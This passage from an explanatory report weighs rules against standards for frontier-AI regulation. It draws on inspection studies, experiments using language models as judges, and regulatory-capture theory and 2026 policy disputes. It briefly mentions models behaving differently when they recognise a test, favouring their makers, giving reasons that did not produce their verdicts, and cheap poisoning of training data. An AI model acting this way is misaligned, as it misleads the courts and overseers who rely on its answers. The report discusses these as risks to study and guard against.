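In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a homelike environment. At about that time, American inspectors worked from more than 500 federal rules. Most inspectors also had to check state rules on the same visit, which brought the total above a thousand.

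In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared how consistently inspectors applied the two systems. They had expected the Australian standards to do badly and had told American regulators, with some embarrassment, that the standards were only a start.

In 50 Australian nursing homes, an experienced nurse inspected the home alongside the government's team of two or three people, without discussing it with them. Each side then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". On the homelike environment, the two sides gave the same rating in 88% of homes before they compared notes and in 94% afterwards. For the total score across all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

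Three American studies had sent two teams to the same homes and counted how many of the faults they recorded were the same.

| Where | Timing of the two inspections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | About a month apart | 8% of all recorded faults |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | One day apart | 25% of the rules cited by the first team |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Same time | 58% of all recorded faults |

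These percentages exaggerate the difference between the countries. The Australian figure counts every rating on which the two sides agreed, including passes, while the American figures count only faults. If the Wisconsin teams had 500 rules to check in each of 20 homes, they made 10,000 ratings and disagreed on about 400, so they agreed 96% of the time by the Australian measure.

The Braithwaites partly answer this objection. Australian inspectors agreed about failures as often as they agreed about passes, and the average home in the study failed 13 of the 31 standards. If the two sides agreed on 88% of those failures, then both recorded about 79% of the failures that either recorded. That is still well above 58%, the best American result and the only one from simultaneous inspections like the Australian ones. The Australian advantage is probably real, but it is much smaller than comparing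 88% with 8% suggests.

The researchers explained the difference using more than 100 inspections they had watched in the two countries. Nobody can check 500 rules in one visit, so American inspectors used the ones they remembered. Nurses tended to find nursing faults, and pharmacists pharmacy faults. When inspectors saw something wrong, they searched the list for a rule to record it under, so two teams that noticed the same problem could easily choose different rules. In one home, the food looked so bad that the team, which had no time to check the dietary rules properly, marked the home as meeting all of them and arranged for a dietician to come two weeks later. The long list gave inspectors more discretion, since they could choose what to cite. The Australian teams could discuss their evidence on all 31 of their standards.

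The Australians also had a shared way to settle what the vague words meant. Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can agree on whether the residents like the food. American inspectors sometimes had to choose between a rule and its purpose. In Chicago, one found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the rules prohibited. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have been upsetting, so he ignored the breach but warned the managers that another inspector might not.

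This agreement depended on more than the wording of the standards. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them together, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Inspectors had to explain their ratings to each home's managers. Even so, the Braithwaites suspected serious inconsistency between Australian states, whose inspectors trained separately. They acknowledged that all the studies were small and flawed.

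Inspectors can also agree with one another and still be wrong. American inspectors who systematically checked how staff gave out medicines often found error rates of 10% or more. The Australian visits consistently missed such problems because the inspectors did not check as closely.

The EU's AI Office could copy much of the Australian method, since it supervises few frontier developers and can discuss all the evidence on each of them. But it would find it harder to agree on what the words in a standard mean. The Australian nursing-home inspectors shared a profession with settled ideas about good care, and they could ask residents whether the place felt like home. The AI Office can't ask victims whether the risk of a disaster was acceptable if the disaster hasn't happened.

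### Finding facts and finding a breach

Another way to make judges agree might be to ask them only about facts and then apply the law to their answers. Suppose a school bans meals that are high in sugar. An inspector would say whether a meal is high in sugar, and if it is, the school has broken the policy. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people asked directly whether a rule was broken reach different results from people asked only about the facts.

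The researchers wrote four short codes, covering clothes at work or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. They collected 2,000 pictures or texts for each code. For every item, 20 people read the code and decided whether the item broke it. Another 20 never saw the code and said only whether the item had any of the features the code banned.

The two methods should give the same results, but having people report only facts led to more findings of a breach under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 63% of the meals that people disagreed about most. The gap remained when the researchers told the people reporting facts what the code was meant to achieve, such as healthy meals.

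Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether something is a breach, because wrongly finding one may harm another person in a way that wrongly calling a meal sugary does not.

The researchers then trained software on each set of answers and tested how well it predicted people's verdicts. The software trained on factual answers was less accurate and found too many breaches. Using the wrong kind of answer reduced accuracy as much as discarding at least half of the data. An automated judge trained on factual answers would therefore be harsher than the people it was meant to imitate. A regulator could make the same mistake without software by giving inspectors a factual checklist and treating every tick as a breach.

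The participants were paid online workers applying invented codes, with nothing at stake, so trained judges might show a smaller gap. The experiment also can't show that the lenient verdicts were right. When a court gives an AI developer the benefit of the doubt, the people its model might harm bear the risk.

### Learning a standard from past rulings

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) argued that AI reverses the usual costs of rules and standards. A language model needs expensive training on past rulings to learn a standard, but can then apply it cheaply to situations that nobody listed in advance. For example, a *fiduciary*, such as an investment adviser, must act in another person's interests. An AI agent told to act as a fiduciary can draw on a great many court decisions about what fiduciaries may do. Nay mainly wanted a better way to instruct AI agents, but a model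 that can predict how a court would view someone's conduct could also help to judge it.

To test this ability, Nay took more than 18,000 American court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and selected the 1,000 that discussed the subject most. An OpenAI model broke these into steps, each with a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. After more filtering, just over 500 opinions remained. Nay then had that model and others predict the court's view from the situation and the action.

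A small model from 2020 was right 27% of the time, worse than the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same verdict. A later model scored 73%, and its successor, released in November 2022, scored 78%.

The model that scored 78% had also written the answer key, which no lawyer had yet checked. Some of the descriptions revealed the answer. In one, a bank "failed to monitor" a pension plan's investments, and the key marked this as conduct the court viewed negatively. The test is now mainly of historical interest because today's models are far more capable.

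A better model still needs rulings to learn from. Courts have decided thousands of disputes about fiduciaries, but hardly any about the precautions a careful frontier developer takes. An AI judge would have to reason from cases in other industries, as a human judge would.

Even if AI made judging much cheaper, standards would not necessarily become the better choice. In the earlier example of five AI developers, a rule that cost an extra $20 million to write saved $8.25 million a year and paid for itself in about 2.4 years. If AI cut the cost of advice and trials by 90%, the rule would save only $825,000 a year and take about 24 years to pay for itself. But AI can also help officials study a problem and write rules. If it also cut the extra cost of writing the rule by 90%, to $2 million, the rule would again pay for itself in about 2.4 years.

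Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that machines would eventually make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. Each command would be as clear as a rule and as closely tailored as a standard. When someone had to make a decision, the machine would give them the command for that exact situation. A driver might learn that the speed limit on this road, in this rain, is 43 miles per hour. An AI developer might submit its test results and learn that it must run two more tests before release.

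This works best where officials can measure the goal. If the goal is fewer road deaths, officials can use the records of thousands of crashes a year to check whether the commands are working. There is no such record for AI disasters, and a machine would lack the same probabilities whose absence makes the Hand formula hard to apply.

Legal scholars have also objected on principle. Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue that unrestrained personalisation of law by computers is incompatible with the agency a state should allow individuals and keep for itself. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, questions whether perfect compliance is a sensible ideal for fallible people. A practical worry is that a developer that waits for its next instruction has less reason to look for dangers the machine has missed.

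### What 26 models call reasonable

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared people's and models' views of what is reasonable. The Duke University researchers put 25 questions to 26 models from six developers and to 500 people recruited online. The questions included how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how long the police may stop a driver. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable for each question, and the other half gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times.

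The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were more uniform. On the question about the landlord's notice, for example, nearly every model answered 24 hours. The table gives the median answer to five of the questions and the typical distance from it, which is the median gap between that answer and the individual answers.

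| Question | People's median | Models' median | Typical distance, people | Typical distance, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 points | 2 points |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 0 minutes |
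| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 8 days | 60 days |

The models varied more than people did on a few questions, including immigrant detention. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement and that no model's median is wildly different from people's. That is hard to accept when one median is nine times the other. They also report that the models tended to favour governments and companies, and that their answers were slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated.

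Some of this apparent bias may reflect legal knowledge. The researchers asked for "legally reasonable" amounts. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and California law presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable. A model that had learned these figures might repeat them, while most people would go by their own sense of fairness.

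No law requires a carmaker to spend 5% of its profits on extra safety features, so that answer is more worrying for AI. A judge with the same leaning might let developers spend a third of what the public expects. The public could be wrong, since few people know what carmakers earn or what safety features cost.

The study is weak evidence about how AI would decide a real case. The researchers gave the models little context, asked for a single number, and told them not to reason before answering. A court would provide evidence and arguments from both sides. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers hadn't designed the questions to detect a bias towards companies.

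The comparison may also overstate how much more consistent an AI judge would be. Some of the AI's uniformity comes from running one model 20 times. The human answers came from individuals, whereas a jury discusses a case and gives one verdict, and juries probably differ from one another less than individual jurors do.

### An appeal judge without sympathy

In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

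The defendant's character influenced the judges, but precedent didn't. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by the defendant's character, much like law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different instructions to make it behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

Posner described a later experiment in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no errors.

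Posner still doesn't want AI to replace judges. He pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and few people would want them as judges. He also noted that a model can produce a plausible legal argument that isn't the real cause of its decision. This is a serious defect under a standard, because other developers rely on a court's reasons to work out what they must do. If those reasons did not produce the verdict, they are a poor guide to how the court will decide the next case.

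Both experiments suit AI judges because there was existing law to follow. A judge applying a standard of reasonable care must often decide how much weight existing practice deserves. An AI judge that stays close to past rulings and common practice might have excused the owners of the tugs without radios in *The T.J. Hooper*. But sympathy for a defendant is a bad reason to excuse carelessness, and an AI judge that ignores such sympathy would treat a famous laboratory and an obscure start-up more evenly.

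### When every court makes the same mistake

If every court used the same AI model, a developer could ask the model about its precautions before release and be fairly sure of the verdict. In Calfee and Craswell's analysis, the standard would become clear, and the developer would have no reason to spend more on safety than the court required. This is a gain if the court requires the right amount. If the AI's standard were consistently too low, every developer could spend too little with little risk of liability. Human judges who disagree leave a careless developer with at least some chance of losing.

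Agreement is also weaker evidence of a correct verdict when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. Three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes will still be right only 80% of the time, and an appeal court using the same model would repeat those mistakes.

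Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Patel and colleagues cite research showing that models from different developers often converge on similar answers, possibly because they learn from much of the same web data. Coan and Surden (2025) write that models' legal analysis seems neutral and objective, which recalls lawyers' old hope of removing human subjectivity from judging. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen call this a false promise.

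One advantage of shared mistakes is that researchers can look for them in advance. They can give an AI judge thousands of imaginary cases, changing one fact at a time to see what alters the verdict, which nobody can do with a jury. Once they find a fault, the developer can correct it in every court at once, whereas retraining hundreds of judges would take years.

Testing an AI judge requires someone to know the right verdict, and a model that recognises a test may answer differently in a real dispute. Courts could deal with both problems by sending a random sample of real cases to human judges who don't see the model's answer. This sampling would cost money and would have to continue as long as the courts used the model, because each new version could have new faults.

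### A developer's model as judge of developers

Courts would probably want to use the most capable models, which are made by the same companies that frontier AI laws are meant to govern. If a judge used an OpenAI model to help decide California's suit against OpenAI, the conflict of interest would be obvious. Using a competitor's model would create a different conflict, since the competitor might gain from a ruling against OpenAI. All of these companies would also gain from a precedent that required little of the industry.

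A model could favour its maker even if the company never deliberately rigged it. Developers choose which answers to reward in training, and a model that has learned to describe its maker's safety policies as sensible might also treat following them as reasonable care. Patel and colleagues didn't test whether models favour their own makers. Someone independent should run that test before a court relies on a model in a case about AI.

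Outsiders could interfere too. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports a panel discussion in which one speaker described research by Google computer scientists. The research suggested that someone could plant a false fact in language models' training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

A court could reduce these risks by using a model with publicly available weights, keeping the same version throughout a case and letting both sides examine it. Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so the court would give up some accuracy. Public weights would also let a company test thousands of versions of its argument on the model and submit the one that wins.

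American courts still expect a person to decide. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper how he used AI in his work. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). Yet surveys that Posner cited suggest most federal judges already use AI tools in some way.

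Posner thinks AI may take hold first in private arbitration, where the parties agree to accept a decision from someone other than a court. The American Arbitration Association has developed a platform for AI-driven arbitration, which should be faster and much cheaper than the usual process. Many companies' terms of service require customers to accept arbitration. Unless the law or the arbitration body prevents it, a chatbot company could send its customers' complaints to an arbitrator that runs on the company's own model.

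## How regulated firms can bend a vague standard

Somebody must decide what a broad duty such as "reasonable care" requires, and the companies that have to comply have the strongest reasons to influence that decision. A chatbot company that sent complaints to an arbitrator running on its own model would control the judge directly, but most companies can only influence the judge.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator or standard comes to serve the firms it should restrain. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly in its favour. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. By his account, the oil industry would have gained just as much from $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would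 have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business, while import quotas protected existing refiners. Few voters will study oil policy to save $25, and a public vote on every such question would be far too expensive.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". According to an article in ProMarket, his first mistake was the words "as a rule", which claim too much. Later writers define capture more narrowly. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) requires both industry influence and a resulting policy that harms the public interest. Under that definition, a company that persuades a regulator to do something sensible has not captured it. The harmful policy can be either too weak or too strict.

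### How firms influence what a standard requires

An official who must decide whether a developer tested its model properly needs to know which other tests exist, what they cost and what they miss. Most people with this knowledge work for the developers. Frontier AI has all three features that, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, make regulatory capture most likely: the technology changes fast, firms know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

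For a study linked to the research organisation RAND, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table shows the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
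|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as a model for regulation | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings with officials | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding details of a model's training | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

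A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

Public consultations offer less support for the idea that companies overwhelm officials with information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The study counted citations, so it doesn't show whose comments changed officials' minds, and it couldn't cover what companies tell officials in private.

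Companies can also influence a standard through their own conduct, because industry custom is evidence of reasonable care. A court can reject that custom under *The T.J. Hooper*, but if every frontier developer omits a precaution, a claimant can't point to a competitor that took it. The former staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices, which would spare them new spending and force competitors to catch up.

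Companies also often write the first draft of the guidance that explains a broad duty, as large developers do with their safety frameworks under SB 53. Several of the experts worried that policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, were setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful, since a voluntary policy may be good.

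Companies also hire officials. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. A think-tank expert predicted that such moves could become as common as they are in the defence industry, because a company's survival might depend on "how one line of law is interpreted". An official who hopes for a job with a developer can help it without breaking any rule, since a generous reading of a vague standard may be defensible. Other experts thought that movement between government and industry was not yet a major problem.

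Finally, a company can settle the cases it expects to lose. Suppose ten people sue a chatbot company over the same missing safeguard, and its lawyers expect to win five cases and lose five. If the company settles the five it expects to lose and wins the rest, all the published rulings will be in its favor. Other developers may then conclude that the law doesn't require the safeguard. The claimants who settled may be satisfied, since they had no reason to turn down money to set a precedent.

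### When it pays to wait

A company can sometimes weaken a standard without contacting any official. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a regulator that doesn't know how much a precaution costs each firm. To write a rule, the regulator has to guess those costs. Under a standard, firms act first, and the regulator looks at their choices before deciding what to require of everyone. Those choices can reveal the costs, but a large firm may choose differently because it knows its choice will influence the requirement.

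Suppose there is one developer, and a safeguard for its model would be worth 10 to the public. The safeguard costs 6 to build in from the start and 12 to add later.

| Developer's choice | Public benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the safeguard in | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Add it later | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer receives none of the benefit, so it would rather not pay for the safeguard. If it leaves the safeguard out, the regulator has to decide whether to demand a change that costs 12 and has a benefit of only 10. An honest regulator that weighs costs against benefits won't demand it. The developer can foresee this, so it leaves the safeguard out and the public gains nothing. A rule set in advance would have required the developer to include the safeguard from the start, for a net gain of 4.

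If adding the safeguard later cost only 9, the regulator would demand it, and the developer would build it in for 6 to avoid paying 9. Waiting therefore pays, and a rule would do better, when

*c* < *b* < *c* + *k*

where *b* is the public benefit, *c* is the cost of building the safeguard in, and *k* is the extra cost of adding it late.

The rule is a good idea only if the regulator is fairly confident that the safeguard is cheap. If the safeguard might cost 15 to build in instead of 6, the rule could lose 5 instead of gaining 4, so the regulator should impose it only if the chance of the lower cost is above 5/9 (about 56%).

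Kotowski and colleagues also show that a standard can beat a rule even with a single firm. Suppose the safeguard brings the same benefit of 10, but costs 2 to run if it suits the developer's systems and 18 if it doesn't. Adding or removing it late costs 3. If the regulator assumes that any developer without the safeguard could run it for 2, and so demands it, both kinds of developer will install it at the start. The regulator can then let the developer remove it, which is worth paying 3 for only if the running cost is 18. If both running costs are equally likely, the average gain is 2.5, compared with zero under a rule that always required the safeguard.

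With many small firms, no single firm can affect the regulator's decision by holding back. In one of the paper's examples, with the figures multiplied by 100, a safeguard brings a benefit of 50 at each firm and costs 10 at some firms and 100 at others. Adding or removing it late costs 5. The regulator has no idea what share of firms have low costs. Requiring the safeguard everywhere would cost an average of 55 per firm, which is more than the benefit of 50, so the best rule is to require nothing, which brings no gain.

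Under a standard, firms with low costs install the safeguard and the others wait. A low-cost firm treats its own costs as a sign that other firms' costs are low too, so it expects a strict requirement. The regulator then requires the safeguard everywhere if more than 55% of firms have installed it. The average gain is about 7.6 per firm, even after subtracting what some firms pay to change course. But the firms might all wait, and then the regulator would learn nothing.

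The model assumes that the regulator is honest, knows the size of the public benefit and can't punish firms for their earlier choices. The last assumption matters most. In the first example, a developer facing a penalty of 7 for omitting the safeguard would build it in for 6, even if the regulator never demanded a late change. Damages can have the same effect. A negligence court asks whether the developer should have installed the safeguard before release, when it cost 6, so the later cost of 12 is no defence.

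### Which case frontier AI resembles

Frontier AI is closer to the example with one firm. Regulators can learn only a little about costs from five developers, and each developer knows that its own conduct will influence what regulators expect of the others.

How much a developer gains by waiting depends on the safeguard. Even after release, a developer can add a filter that checks the model's answers. Removing dangerous biology from the training data is much cheaper before training than afterwards, when the developer may have to train the model again. A regulator that could only order future changes would therefore have more trouble with training data than with filters.

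Competition can discourage developers from waiting. A developer with a cheap safeguard may want regulators to know about it, because a requirement would cost its rivals more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes competitive pressure from hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in telling this story and gives no figures. Even if he is right, the effect is probably weaker for precautions that every developer would rather avoid, such as postponing a profitable release.

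### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

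The companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum those auditors should expect.

The Accord could still influence what courts treat as reasonable care. If sued, a signatory can argue that it took the same precautions as its main competitors. But a claimant can use the Accord too, since a company that promised an outside audit and never arranged one would struggle to argue that audits are impractical.

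The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, officials will start from terms that the companies have already accepted. Outside audits would still be an advance on SB 53, because legislators removed an audit requirement from that bill. The advance would be smaller if a company could replace an auditor that criticises it.

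### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei wants Congress to impose stronger duties. His outline for a federal law, published on 30 November, has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Under the outline, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

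David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had already attacked the draft bill he attributed to Anthropic, but told his followers that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. He would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

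Stigler's theory supports part of Sacks's case. If testing and audits cost each developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises an essay in which the economist Sam Peltzman argues that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms similarly led many smaller American banks to leave the market.

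Anthropic also has a lead to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants more outside control of AI companies, but he doesn't want Amodei to decide what form that control takes.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has long argued for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Amodei's main argument is that commercial competition can push companies into a "race to the bottom". A company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors, so even if it cared only about safety, it would want a law that binds everyone. He also says that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which presumably costs it something.

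A company's support for a law is therefore poor evidence of its motive. A law that suits Anthropic might also suit the public, so it isn't necessarily the result of regulatory capture. Under Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, nobody can say whether the plan qualifies until its terms are clear enough to compare with the public interest.

Their interviews don't settle the dispute either. Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One of them thought this unlikely because AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. Karpf reports that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row, so that reason is out of date and Sacks's concern is more plausible than it was in early 2024.

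But the experts' greater fear applies to Sacks's own position. Sacks is a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, describes how an industry can complain of capture to defeat regulation it dislikes.

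The details of a bill would be better evidence of whether it protects large companies than either man's interests. It would be more likely to protect them if it covered start-ups far from the frontier, or if compliance shielded a developer from lawsuits. A waiting period that applied only to the company with the strongest model could let rivals catch up, while one that applied to everyone might preserve the existing ranking. Unlike the waiting period, which would be a rule, the power to block "risky" training would be a standard, and developers would compete to influence what counted as risky.

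### Firms capture rules too

Stigler's best examples of capture are rules. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Stigler found that weight limits across the country were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were better, and where railway journeys were long enough that trucks were less of a threat.

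Kotowski and colleagues call rules immune to strategic behaviour, but they assume the regulator already has an unbiased estimate of what care costs. In practice, firms can exaggerate that cost while officials are writing a rule. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that the Act would cover fewer models.

Firms therefore have reasons to influence both rules and standards. Critics can check whether a rule was weakened by comparing the limit in the first draft with the limit in the last. They may miss the weakening of a standard, because officials can do it through dozens of unpublished decisions not to act. But a company can safely follow a rule that industry has weakened until someone amends it, whereas the next court to apply a standard can refuse to accept a careless industry custom.

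Groups other than the regulated firms can also influence how a vague standard is interpreted. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of established groups in education, healthcare, law and the media, and that these groups could put pressure on a central AI regulator. They might want it to define "safe" so strictly that AI could not compete with them.

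### Courts, juries and agencies

A company's opportunities to influence a standard depend on who applies it.

| Who decides | Main opportunities for a company | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | Better-paid experts; settlement before trial | Jurors serve on one case and then go home |
| Judge | Choosing which cases to fight; donations in states that elect judges | Appeals; judges hear cases about many industries |
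| Agency | Years of contact; control of technical information; jobs for officials | The agency can demand records and compare companies |

Juries are the hardest for firms to influence in advance, because nobody knows who the jurors will be until shortly before the trial. But jurors also know the least about AI and must rely on experts paid by the two sides. An agency can learn much more and can act before anyone suffers harm, but it deals with the same few companies year after year. Politicians can also pressure it, as they did the Financial Services Authority when they wanted lighter regulation.

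Another danger is that an agency may not explain its decisions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers have a reason to please officials as well as to make their models safe, and outsiders can't tell which won approval.

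### Protecting the standard

Published reasons make favouritism easier to detect, though officials can write them as a formality. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author thinks agencies discuss comments partly to protect their decisions in court. An AI regulator should also explain its decisions not to act, because a standard usually becomes lax through such decisions. It would have to leave out some details to protect trade secrets and security.

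Private lawsuits mean a company must persuade more than one decision-maker. Under ARI's proposal, a developer that satisfied the federal regulator would gain neither immunity from state liability nor a presumption in its favour. If the regulator had become too friendly, a court could still find the developer careless. However, developers would have less certainty, and a lawsuit usually requires someone to have been harmed.

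Public-interest groups could challenge lenient decisions earlier if the law allowed it. At present a regulator faces more legal risk from being strict than from being lenient. Banks and car lenders have challenged British regulators' decisions in court, but people who face a small risk from a lenient decision rarely have the money or the legal right to do the same. American federal courts generally require a concrete injury, and a slightly higher chance of disaster may not count as one.

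In Britain, certain consumer groups can send a regulator a "super-complaint", which is cheaper than a lawsuit, and the regulator must publish a response within 90 days. Citizens Advice, a charity, made one about payment protection insurance in 2005. A legal challenge by the banks did not end until 2011, so the procedure does not guarantee a quick resolution, but it does stop a regulator from ignoring a problem. An AI law could give safety and consumer groups the same right.

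To make auditors less dependent on the developers they examine, ARI would have developers pay examination fees into a fund that the regulator controls. It would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from one developer, rotate examiners, and limit their ability to take jobs at companies they had examined. An auditor with only five developers as clients could not meet a cap below 20%, because at least one of them would supply 20% or more of its revenue. Rotation and job limits would also shrink an already small pool of experts. ARI's plan therefore depends on a government team that can do the work itself. Only that team would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

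Even an honest, well-funded regulator could face a developer that had left out a safeguard until it was too expensive to add. Penalizing the original omission would help. Kotowski and colleagues also suggest a hybrid, in which a rule first excludes the least careful options and a regulator later judges the rest against a standard. For example, a legislature could require developers to remove specified dangerous material before training begins, and leave a regulator to judge their answer filters after release.

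## Turning judgements into rules over time

A legislature doesn't have to decide once and for all which AI safety duties to spell out and which to leave to later judgement. For instance, a regulator that has judged several developers' answer filters can publish what it learned, so that the next developer has less to guess. Courts, regulators and legislatures have five main ways to make a vague duty more specific.

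| Method | Who writes the content | Usual speed | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Courts, one case at a time | Years | The parties settle, or the court decides the case on another point |
| Regulator's guidance | The regulator | Months | Firms copy the published examples without thinking about their own risks |
| Industry code | Trade bodies or outside experts, often with official approval | Months to a few years | Companies write down what they already do |
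| Safe harbour | A legislature, a regulator or an approved private body | Depends on the author | Firms do what earns protection and stop there |
| Scheduled rewriting | A regulator or legislature, at fixed intervals | As often as the law requires | The technology changes between revisions |

Guidance is often the quickest way to turn judgements into rules because the regulator doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. It also reduces what Black calls "interpretative risk", the danger that a firm will read a principle differently from whoever has the final say.

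Black also cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, who argues that officials can negotiate over a principle with firms that know their duties and want to meet them, but need clear rules for firms that are both ignorant and unwilling. A vague duty that works for three well-staffed AI developers may therefore need more specific requirements once thirty companies must comply.

### An order to be reasonable

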